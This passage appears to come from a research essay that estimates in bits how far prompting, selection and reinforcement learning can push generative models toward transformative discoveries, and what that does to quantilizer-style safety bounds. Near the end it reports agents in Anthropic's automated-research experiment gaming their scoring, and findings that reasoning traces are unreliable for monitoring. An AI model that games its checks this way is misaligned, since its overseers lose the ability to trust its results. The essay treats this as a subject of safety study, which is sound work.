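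Another way to ask for less is to divide the problem into, say, ten modest requests run in parallel, each of which can stay above the floor. Feeding the output of one request into the next loses this advantage, because a year's worth of research is less likely to appear overnight than over a year. The risks of parallel requests also add up, unless they share a cause. For example, if the model's predictions all rest on the same answer to whether manipulative AIs exist, either all the outputs are affected or none are.

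### Five kinds of condition

The simplest condition is a famous author's name. If transformative scientists wrote 1 in 10,000 papers, a name that reliably produced papers like theirs would supply 13.3 bits. The remaining 4.9 of the 18.2 bits would have to come from elsewhere, because even these scientists wrote mostly ordinary papers. But on the web, Einstein's name also appears on biographies, jokes and misattributed quotations, and a new paper with his name and this year's date is almost certainly a joke.

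Developers can also label each training document by quality and later ask the model for work with the top label. If that label covers a tenth of the documents, it supplies at most 3.3 bits. A label for the top 1 in 300,000 could supply all 18.2 bits, but someone would have to identify the papers that qualify, and among 100 million there would be only about 330, which is very few to learn from.

Ratings are a finer-grained version of the same idea. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* described training a model on records that include a reward, such as a video game score, then asking for a reward in the top 5 percent of those seen in training. This supplies 4.3 bits and directly gives a quantilizer. The commenter thought a phrase like "Nobel prize winning research" works as an implicit reward label in ordinary text. In science, the closest thing to a score is a citation count,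 but the most cited papers are mostly old. A model asked for a paper with 50,000 citations might well write something that resembles a classic instead of something new.

Describing the problem is another way to avoid the impostors, because it makes no claim about quality. The prompt can contain the puzzling measurements, the failed explanations and the relevant data. If 1 problem in 15 is ready for a transformative answer, choosing one that is ready supplies 3.9 bits. These are more reliable than the bits from praise, because the details are true and give no sign that the text is fiction. But most papers on a promising problem are still ordinary.

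The most informative condition might be the state of knowledge just before a discovery. A model trained only on text from before 1905 could be given everything physicists knew about light and motion and asked to write the next paper. It could not copy Einstein's paper on relativity. Hubinger and colleagues discuss training only on past data for a different reason, to exclude text from a period when powerful AI may exist, and they note that the model would have less to learn from. Giving a modern model the same context is easier, but it has already seen relativity, so a correct answer would show only that it remembered.

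Even a perfect reconstruction of 1905 might supply only part of the 18.2 bits. If 1,000 physicists could have written on the same problem with the same knowledge and one of them found the answer, 10 bits would remain. For discoveries nobody has made yet, we also don't know which fields are in the position physics was in in 1905.

### Experiments with labels

Labeling training data changes what a model writes. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) found that models met human preferences much better when those preferences were used from the start of training than when they were added by fine-tuning after ordinary training. One of their methods labels text as good or bad during training, then asks the model for good text. But avoiding offensive text, one of the preferences they tested, is not a rare achievement.

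In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the name of the source website in front of each document for the first 90 percent of training. They could then improve the model's answers by putting a suitable website name in front of a question. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, a model with 1.6 billion parameters answered 54.7 percent of questions correctly without a website name, 60.9 percent with that of the trivia site Fact Monster, and 53.6 percent with that of the message board 4chan. Website names invented to suit each test helped less, raising the average across ten tests from 56.7 to 57.2 percent. The same invented names made almost no difference to a model trained without website names.

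Labels that describe quality directly did worse in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* by Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025). Their labels came from a program that rated web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Asking for a score of 5 raised the model's average on nine tests from 46.6 to 47.0 percent, while a model trained without any labels scored 46.7. A transformative paper might not rate well for educational value.

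Part of the trouble was that the scores were too coarse. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) used scores at least ten times finer, and the model reached the same test results with 40 percent less training text. Naming the source website saved about as much. Using both gave a faster start but no lasting advantage over a model trained without labels. These results measure the speed of learning, not how many bits a label supplies in a prompt, but they do show that two useful labels can help less together than either does alone.

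### Experiments with expert roles

Many people tell chatbots to act as experts. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2023), an early test of this practice, found that giving a model a role did not improve its performance. Accuracy was only weakly related to how closely the role matched the question.

*Prompting Science Report 4* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) reported similar results with harder questions. Telling a model it was a "world-class physics expert" did not reliably make it more accurate, but telling it that it was a layperson or a young child often made it less accurate. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*, the tests covered six models and used graduate-level questions in science, engineering and law.

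Developers have already trained chatbots to give the best answers they can, so asking one to answer as an expert adds little, whereas asking it to answer as a child still moves it away from its usual behavior. A base model that imitates everyone on the internet would gain more from being asked to answer as an expert.

Expert roles can also reduce accuracy. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested 12 roles on six models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, accuracy fell from 71.6 percent without a role to 68.0 percent with the shortest expert description and 66.3 percent with a long one. In one example, a small model correctly gave the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice as 35 in 36, but got it wrong when given the role of a mathematician.

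The same roles improved writing and raised scores for science and engineering answers by 0.60 points out of 10. The roles added no facts, so Hu and colleagues attribute the science and engineering gain to structure that the judge, another language model, preferred. This is a small example of the impostor problem, because asking for an expert made the answers look more expert.

The table converts some of these results into bits by comparing the odds of success with and without the condition. The conversion is rough because an average over many questions doesn't show how much the odds changed on each one.

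| Condition | Measure | Without | With | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact Monster as source (Gao and colleagues) | Correct on CommonsenseQA | 54.7% | 60.9% | +0.37 bits |
| 4chan as source (Gao and colleagues) | Correct on CommonsenseQA | 54.7% | 53.6% | −0.06 bits |
| Top quality score (Fan and colleagues) | Average on nine tests | 46.6% | 47.0% | +0.02 bits |
| Shortest expert role (Hu and colleagues) | Correct on MMLU | 71.6% | 68.0% | −0.25 bits |
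| Long expert role (Hu and colleagues) | Correct on MMLU | 71.6% | 66.3% | −0.36 bits |
| Safety monitor role (Hu and colleagues) | Refusals of harmful requests | 53.2% | 70.9% | +1.10 bits |

The largest change is in how the model behaves. The changes in what it gets right are all below half a bit, far from 18 bits. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the models succeeded about half the time or more even without a condition, and the models in the label experiments were very small. Nobody seems to have measured how much a label or role raises the frequency of work that is rare without one.

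Hu and colleagues also found that, in models trained to imitate another model's step-by-step reasoning, every role improved scores for reasoning, coding and science by similar amounts. The Bayesian account does not predict this. If a role worked as evidence about the author, a mathematician should help with mathematics more than a novelist does. Hu and colleagues conclude that any long, structured prompt triggered more of the reasoning the models had learned. For such models, the reasoning a prompt triggers may matter more than what the prompt implies about the author.

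### Adding up the bits

If the prompt supplies c of the 18.2 bits, selection has to supply the rest, which takes about 2^(18.2 − c) samples per success. The last column assumes a verifier that passes every success and 1 in 1,000 other samples.

| Bits from the prompt | Chance per sample | Samples for a 95% chance of success | Genuine share of what the verifier passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 300,000 | 900,000 | 0.3% |
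| 4 | 1 in 19,000 | 56,000 | 5% |
| 8.2 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50% |
| 12 | 1 in 73 | 220 | 93% |

Since samples are easy to generate, the last column matters more than the one before it. When the prompt supplies 8.2 bits, half of the samples this verifier passes are genuine.

That is too optimistic if the 8.2 bits come from asking for a revolutionary theory. The other 999 samples would then be imitations, which resemble genuine revolutionary theories more closely than ordinary papers do. If the verifier wrongly passed 1 in 20 of them instead of 1 in 1,000, only 2 percent of the samples it passed would be genuine. The verifier would supply 4.3 bits instead of 10, because the prompt would already have excluded the samples that are easiest to reject.

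So the bits add up only when each step supplies evidence that the others do not. Describing a ripe problem in the prompt and then checking the model's predictions against new data should produce little overlap in evidence. But if the prompt asks for a paper experts would admire, and a language model then judges whether they would admire it, almost all of the evidence could be the same.

### The same arithmetic for harm

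The ceiling on what a prompt can do for good work is also a ceiling on what it can do for harm. For any harm H,

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E) ≤ P(H) / P(E)

A description that fits 1 text in 300,000 can therefore make a harmful output up to 300,000 times as likely. This bound is the quantilizer's, with P(E) in place of q. When developers use both methods, the limits multiply. If the description fits 1 text in 300 and they then pick from the top 1 in 1,000 outputs, the combined limit is again 300,000. Conditioning requires fewer samples than equally strict selection, but in the worst case it raises the probability of a harmful output by just as much.

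It can use up more, because a prompt may contain details that don't help. Suppose 1 paper in 1,000 comes from Vienna, whatever its quality. Asking for a paper from Vienna then supplies no bits toward transformative work, but it raises the limit on harm a thousandfold. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* therefore recommends the broadest condition that still gets the desired result. The impostor example requires more detail, but the details worth including are those that nearly all genuine work has and nearly all impostors lack.

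*RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021) applies the bound to the exact wording of a prompt. It compares a model that continues a prompt to a quantilizer whose q is the probability that a human would write that prompt. This probability is so low that the guarantee is very weak. If each word had a 1 in 50 chance of being the next one a person wrote, a 40-word prompt would have a probability of about 1 in 2^226, and the resulting limit would be too loose to rule out even the rarest harm.

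The change in risk depends on P(E | H) / P(E), which compares how often the description occurs with harmful text to how often it occurs with text in general. Most of the wording of an ordinary prompt is unrelated to harm, so this ratio can be close to 1 even when P(E) is tiny. It can also be below 1. Gao and colleagues found that naming Wikipedia as the source made toxic text less likely, and Hu and colleagues' safety monitor refused harmful requests more often.

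Asking for great ability probably moves the ratio the other way. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests that prompting for a good and extremely capable person, rather than just a good one, would raise the odds of bad outcomes, since capable people can do more damage by accident. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* argues that describing a character in detail takes many bits of information, but turning it into its opposite takes only a few more. If so, a prompt that specifies a brilliant and honest scientist also provides most of the information needed to specify a brilliant and dishonest one.

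## Checking the estimate against what AI systems now do

The estimate assumes that a model trained on human work produces good work as rarely as humans do. If that were true of today's systems, they would almost never solve a problem that no one in the field had been able to solve. In mathematics they now do so regularly, so the assumption does not hold there. There is less evidence on whether it also fails for founding or remaking a science.

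### The mathematics results of 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 open problems. OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). That is a success rate of about 9.3 percent, or 3.4 bits. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27 percent. The rate for full solutions alone is about 1 in 17, or 4.1 bits.

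Heavy selection doesn't explain this. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this amounts to $100 to $1,000 and 1 to 20 million tokens (the words and word fragments that language models write). If failures cost as much as successes, each full solution cost between $1,700 and $17,000.

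That calculation is possible only because OpenAI gave the number of attempts. In August it had announced ten results that cost under $2,000 each, and Willison (2026) pointed out that nobody outside the company knew how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving. The success rate also depends on the choice of problems. In an earlier announcement, OpenAI reported a rate of 45 percent, five times the October figure.

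The October solutions cover 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI systems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked problems by how often papers mention them, and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous of these problems, on November 20.

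Counterexamples, which can sometimes be found by brute-force search, make up only 21 percent of the October results. Few errors have been found so far. OpenAI withdrew three papers the day after releasing them because a sign error in one invalidated a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Another 14 papers needed repairs. For 42 percent of the problems, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

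### Why 9 percent is not comparable to 1 in 300,000

A rate of 9.3 percent is about 28,000 times 1 in 300,000, a difference of 14.8 bits. The 9.3 percent is a rate per attempt at problems that somebody had already written down, most of which would not transform a science if solved, while the 1 in 300,000 is a rate per researcher based on a whole career's achievements. The ratio therefore does not mean that the model is 28,000 times as likely as a random researcher to transform a science.

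A fairer comparison uses only the best results. Leech and colleagues class at least three results as "Fields Medal level". Three in 4,000 is about 1 in 1,300, or 10.4 bits. If one of the three is the result on the Riemann zeta function, which did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure, the rate for that procedure is 1 in 2,000, or 11 bits. Work at this level probably belongs with the major discoveries on the longest list, which were produced by 1 in 31,000 researchers (14.9 bits). The model is therefore about four bits ahead, with three hours of work compared to a researcher's whole career.

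We can also estimate how often human attempts of the same length would succeed. Before 2026, fewer than 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems were solved in 34 years, so each had less than a 1 percent chance of being solved in a given year. We guess that each problem received the equivalent of ten full-time mathematicians' work, or 20,000 hours a year. At that rate, a solution took at least 2 million hours on average, and a three-hour attempt had at most a 1 in 670,000 chance of success.

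But three hours of a model's time isn't equivalent to three hours of a person's. At three-quarters of a word per token, a person writing 1,000 words an hour would need 750 hours to write 1 million tokens and 15,000 hours to write 20 million.

| Length of the human attempt | Best-case chance of a solution | Advantage of a model that succeeds 1 time in 17 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 1 in 670,000 | 39,000 times (15.3 bits) |
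| 750 hours | 1 in 2,700 | 160 times (7.3 bits) |
| 15,000 hours | 1 in 130 | 8 times (3.0 bits) |

The table makes the model look somewhat better than it is, because the average problem among the 4,000 is less famous than the top 100 and probably easier. But people think many things they don't write down, so the last row may overestimate the human's time. Even in that row, the model does better than specialists who chose the problem because they thought they had a chance, and a random researcher would do far worse than those specialists.

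The difference between the rows suggests that much of the model's advantage comes from the length of its attempts. Nobody can write several years' worth of notes in an afternoon, so the training data contains no human example of it.

### How training moves a model away from its data

A model can outperform the people it learned from even without rewards for good work. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained a model on chess games by weak players, rated at most 1,000. When made to choose its most probable move nearly every time, rather than choosing moves as often as they appeared in the data, the model played at about 1,500.

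This happened because the players made different mistakes. Suppose each player finds the best move 40 percent of the time and otherwise picks one of six bad moves at random. A model that copies these frequencies plays the best move 40 percent of the time, but one that always picks the most common move plays it every time. This works only where the most common choice is right. Most physicists in 1900 believed that light waves travel through a medium called the ether, so a model trained on their papers and asked for the most common view would have repeated that mistake. Picking the most common answer can therefore raise a model from the level of an ordinary researcher to that of a careful one, but it also filters out correct ideas that most of the field rejects.

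Reinforcement learning has a larger effect. For problems with checkable answers, the model writes several attempts at each, a program marks them right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more probable. This selection happens during training, so developers don't have to repeat it every time someone uses the model.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate in an ideal case. Let π₀(y) be the probability of output y under the base policy. Let the reward r(y) be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let β be the weight of the penalty for drifting from the base policy. The policy with the best balance of reward and penalty is

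π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Correct answers gain a factor of e^(1/β) relative to wrong ones, so training adds 1.44/β bits to the odds. To take a correct answer from 1 in 300,000 to even odds, 1/β has to be about 12.6, which means a β of about 0.08.

In practice, training can't reach that policy if no attempt succeeds. With groups of eight attempts, a solution that appears once in 300,000 tries turns up in about 1 group in 37,500. In all the other groups every attempt fails, so there is nothing to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies this as the reason ordinary reinforcement learning stalls at the limit of what the base model can do, because the problems that most require new ways of reasoning provide no training signal. It proposes a curriculum, which is an ordered series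 of training problems.

Training on easier problems may be enough, because hard problems are often chains of easy steps. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, describe a problem with five independent steps. If a model gets each step right 30 percent of the time, it solves the whole problem 0.24 percent of the time, which looks like total failure in a test of 128 tries. If training raises the success rate on each step to 70 percent, it solves the problem 17 percent of the time.

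Each step gains 1.2 bits, and the chain gains 6.1. With 15 steps, the same improvement per step would gain 18.3 bits, the entire distance to 1 in 300,000. A model could therefore cover that distance without having seen a transformative result in training, provided the result broke down into steps that the model could practice separately.

Wang and colleagues tested the idea on made-up algebra, so that the models could not have memorized the answers. They trained three families of models only on single operations in four algebraic systems, then gave them 800 problems that combined two to five operations. The models solved combinations they could not solve before. Their accuracy on the combined problems correlated with the product of their accuracies on the single steps (0.69 to 0.96). Some individual skills got worse, since training rewards the average over all problems.

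These operations had fixed rules and a clear next step, whereas much of the work in research is finding out what the steps are.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds anything new

Many researchers think that reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to produce answers it could already produce. The main evidence comes from pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k tries. In 2025, Yue and colleagues reported that trained models solved more problems than their base models when each had one try per problem, but fewer when each had a few hundred. They took this to mean that training had concentrated the models' attempts on familiar solutions and lost some rare ones.

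*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes a mechanism for the losses from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which occur on problems that the base model solves only occasionally. If the right approach appears in 1 attempt in 100, then 92 percent of groups of eight attempts don't contain it. Meanwhile, the model may settle on another approach and stop trying the right one. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues more broadly that every gain on a single try comes with a loss over many tries.

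Evidence against the sharpening view has become stronger this year. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) reexamined nine public models trained by reinforcement learning, including four that others had cited as primary evidence for that view. The base model narrowly overtook the trained one by a proper statistical standard in only one case, and that result disappeared after correction for multiple comparisons. An apparent crossover can also depend on the length limit for answers, because a short limit cuts some off before they finish.

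*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems instead of averages. During training, it retested problems that the base model had failed in all of 256 tries. Some became solvable, including some from a test set the model had not trained on. But as training went on, the model could no longer solve more and more of the other problems, so the total number of solvable problems hid the gains. When training used only problems the model had failed in all of eight tries, the total on hard tests rose above the base model's. Both the gains and the losses seem real, and which is larger depends on what developers train on and for how long.

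None of these experiments can show that a solution was absent from the base model. Zero successes in 256 tries shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that the success rate is below about 1 in 85, so it could still be 1 in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 300,000 would take 900,000 failed tries on each problem.

Whether training sharpens a model's existing abilities or adds new ones matters less for the estimate than it might seem. Suppose a base model would produce a certain proof once in 300,000 tries and the trained model produces it once in ten. Some would call this sharpening, and others would say the model had gained an ability it had lacked for any practical purpose. Both sides would agree that how often the base model produces the proof no longer predicts what the trained model does.

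### Posed problems and new frameworks

Solving open problems, even very hard ones, is close to what Kuhn called normal science, because somebody else has decided that the question is worth asking and what would count as an answer. Both decisions are a kind of selection. Mathematicians chose these 4,000 problems over countless dull ones, so the model started with many of the bits already supplied.

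Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, which describes a set of unsolved problems for testing AI, said before the October release that even the most impressive AI results had come from applying known techniques. It added that building a new theory from scratch would be a significant further step.

Some of the October results fit that description. The paper on the Riemann zeta function proves that the function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously excluded zeros from any strip of fixed width. The paper introduces a new sieve but describes its main contribution as making two existing methods of comparison work together. One reader quoted by Leech and colleagues saw "nothing much" original in it, but Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought such a result was "complete science fiction".

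These two reactions are compatible, because a proof can be surprising even if its ideas are not. A combination of known methods might therefore fail Simonton's test for genius.

Roman Sauer found his favorite technique, which replaces a geometric space with an object from the study of dynamical systems, in the solutions to two of the October problems. He wrote that the two problems could not be further apart, and he called both solutions "deeply creative". Although the technique was his, he had not thought to use it there. Transferring methods between distant fields has started new disciplines before, such as molecular biology, which took much from physics and chemistry. A system that knows every technique in the literature may be able to go a long way toward new theory by transfer alone, but so far the evidence consists of solutions to old questions.

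A more direct test would be to train a model only on text from before 1905 and see whether it could arrive at special relativity.

It is hard to avoid giving the model hints. Later editions of old books have prefaces and footnotes that mention Einstein, and even a few of these in the training text could spoil the result. The prompt can also give the answer away, since whoever writes it knows which two or three of the many puzzles of 1904 turned out to matter. The judge would also have to be strict, because Hendrik Lorentz had published most of the equations by 1904 while still assuming an ether, and a model could copy them without arriving at special relativity.

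If only 1 physicist in 1,000 could have found the answer from the same starting point, a model's failure in ten tries would show almost nothing. Failure in 3,000 tries would be more informative, but it might only mean that too little text survives from before 1905 to train a capable model. Success would be much more informative than failure, because the model would have produced a new framework that it could not have read about.

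### Research with experiments

Most sciences can't be done by writing alone, and current AI systems can do more than write. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum.

The AI agents studied how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's guidance, as people may one day have to do with AI systems more capable than themselves. Results were scored on a scale from 0, where the strong model did no better than the weaker one, to 1, where it did as well as it could have if trained on correct answers. Two human researchers spent seven days refining four methods from earlier work and reached 0.23. After five more days and 800 hours of combined work, the AI agents reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

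If the two people worked eight hours a day, the agents had about seven times as many hours. The extra time does not explain the whole gap in scores, but the scores do not reflect equal effort.

A discovery that transforms a field has to work outside the setting where it was found, and the agents' methods transferred unevenly. The best one, which the agents had developed on chat tasks, scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on one of its commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic thinks the trial may have been too simple to show one, but also says that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given.

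When all nine agents in the experiment began from the same instructions, they soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still scored almost three times as high as the humans. Giving each agent a vague but different starting point fixed this. Running nine copies of a model, or 300,000, is therefore not equivalent to picking that many researchers at random. Prescribing a sequence of steps for the agents to follow also made their work much worse.

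Anthropic suggests that running many cheap experiments could make up for a lack of research taste, the sense of which ideas are likely to work. This is again a form of selection, with experiments verifying the ideas. It requires a score that can be computed within hours, and Anthropic chose its problem because it has one. Researchers had no such score for testing continental drift in 1912.

### What happens to the safety guarantee

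A system that succeeds once in 17 tries needs about 50 tries for a 95 percent chance of success, instead of 900,000. If a verifier passes every success and 1 in 1,000 failures, 98 percent of the results it accepts are successes, instead of 0.3 percent.

Such training gives up the guarantee that came from staying close to human behavior, although part of it remains in the ideal case above, where training reaches the best policy for a given penalty. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, Z is at least 1, so no output can become more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it was under the base policy. This is the quantilizer's bound with q = e^(−1/β). At the β that raises the probability of a correct answer from 1 in 300,000 to even odds, a harmful output can also become up to 300,000 times as likely, just as with selection.

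If developers drop the penalty, or keep measuring it from the latest version of the model, no fixed limit remains. Practicing single steps can also make a long sequence of them far more likely. If each of 15 steps becomes 2.3 times as likely, the whole sequence becomes more than 260,000 times as likely, whether the steps make up a proof or a break-in.

Anthropic's experiment produced small examples of agents scoring well for the wrong reason. On mathematics tasks, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. Another was supposed to have a model predict whether pieces of code were correct, but found that it could run them against tests and read off the results. Anthropic caught and disqualified both. It warns that later systems' ideas may be much harder for people to check, and calls the possible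 result an "alien science".

Reading a model's written reasoning is one way to catch such things, but the training that produced these abilities rewards only the final answer, so it doesn't ensure that the reasoning is reliable. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measured whether a second model could work out the answer from the reasoning alone, and whether the reasoning affected the answer. It concluded that rewarding correct answers does not ensure either.

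This matters a great deal for a plan or an experiment, where a person has to decide whether to go ahead, but hardly matters for formal proofs, since Lean checks the proof whatever led the model to write it.

Testing becomes somewhat easier, however. If the trained system gives a good answer in a few dozen tries, testers can examine it directly, and selection then multiplies the risk by a few dozen at most instead of 300,000. Finding no harm in 900,000 outputs would put the risk from choosing the best of 50 at no more than about 1 in 6,000. That limit holds only for the kinds of task tested, and only if the system behaves the same way outside testing.
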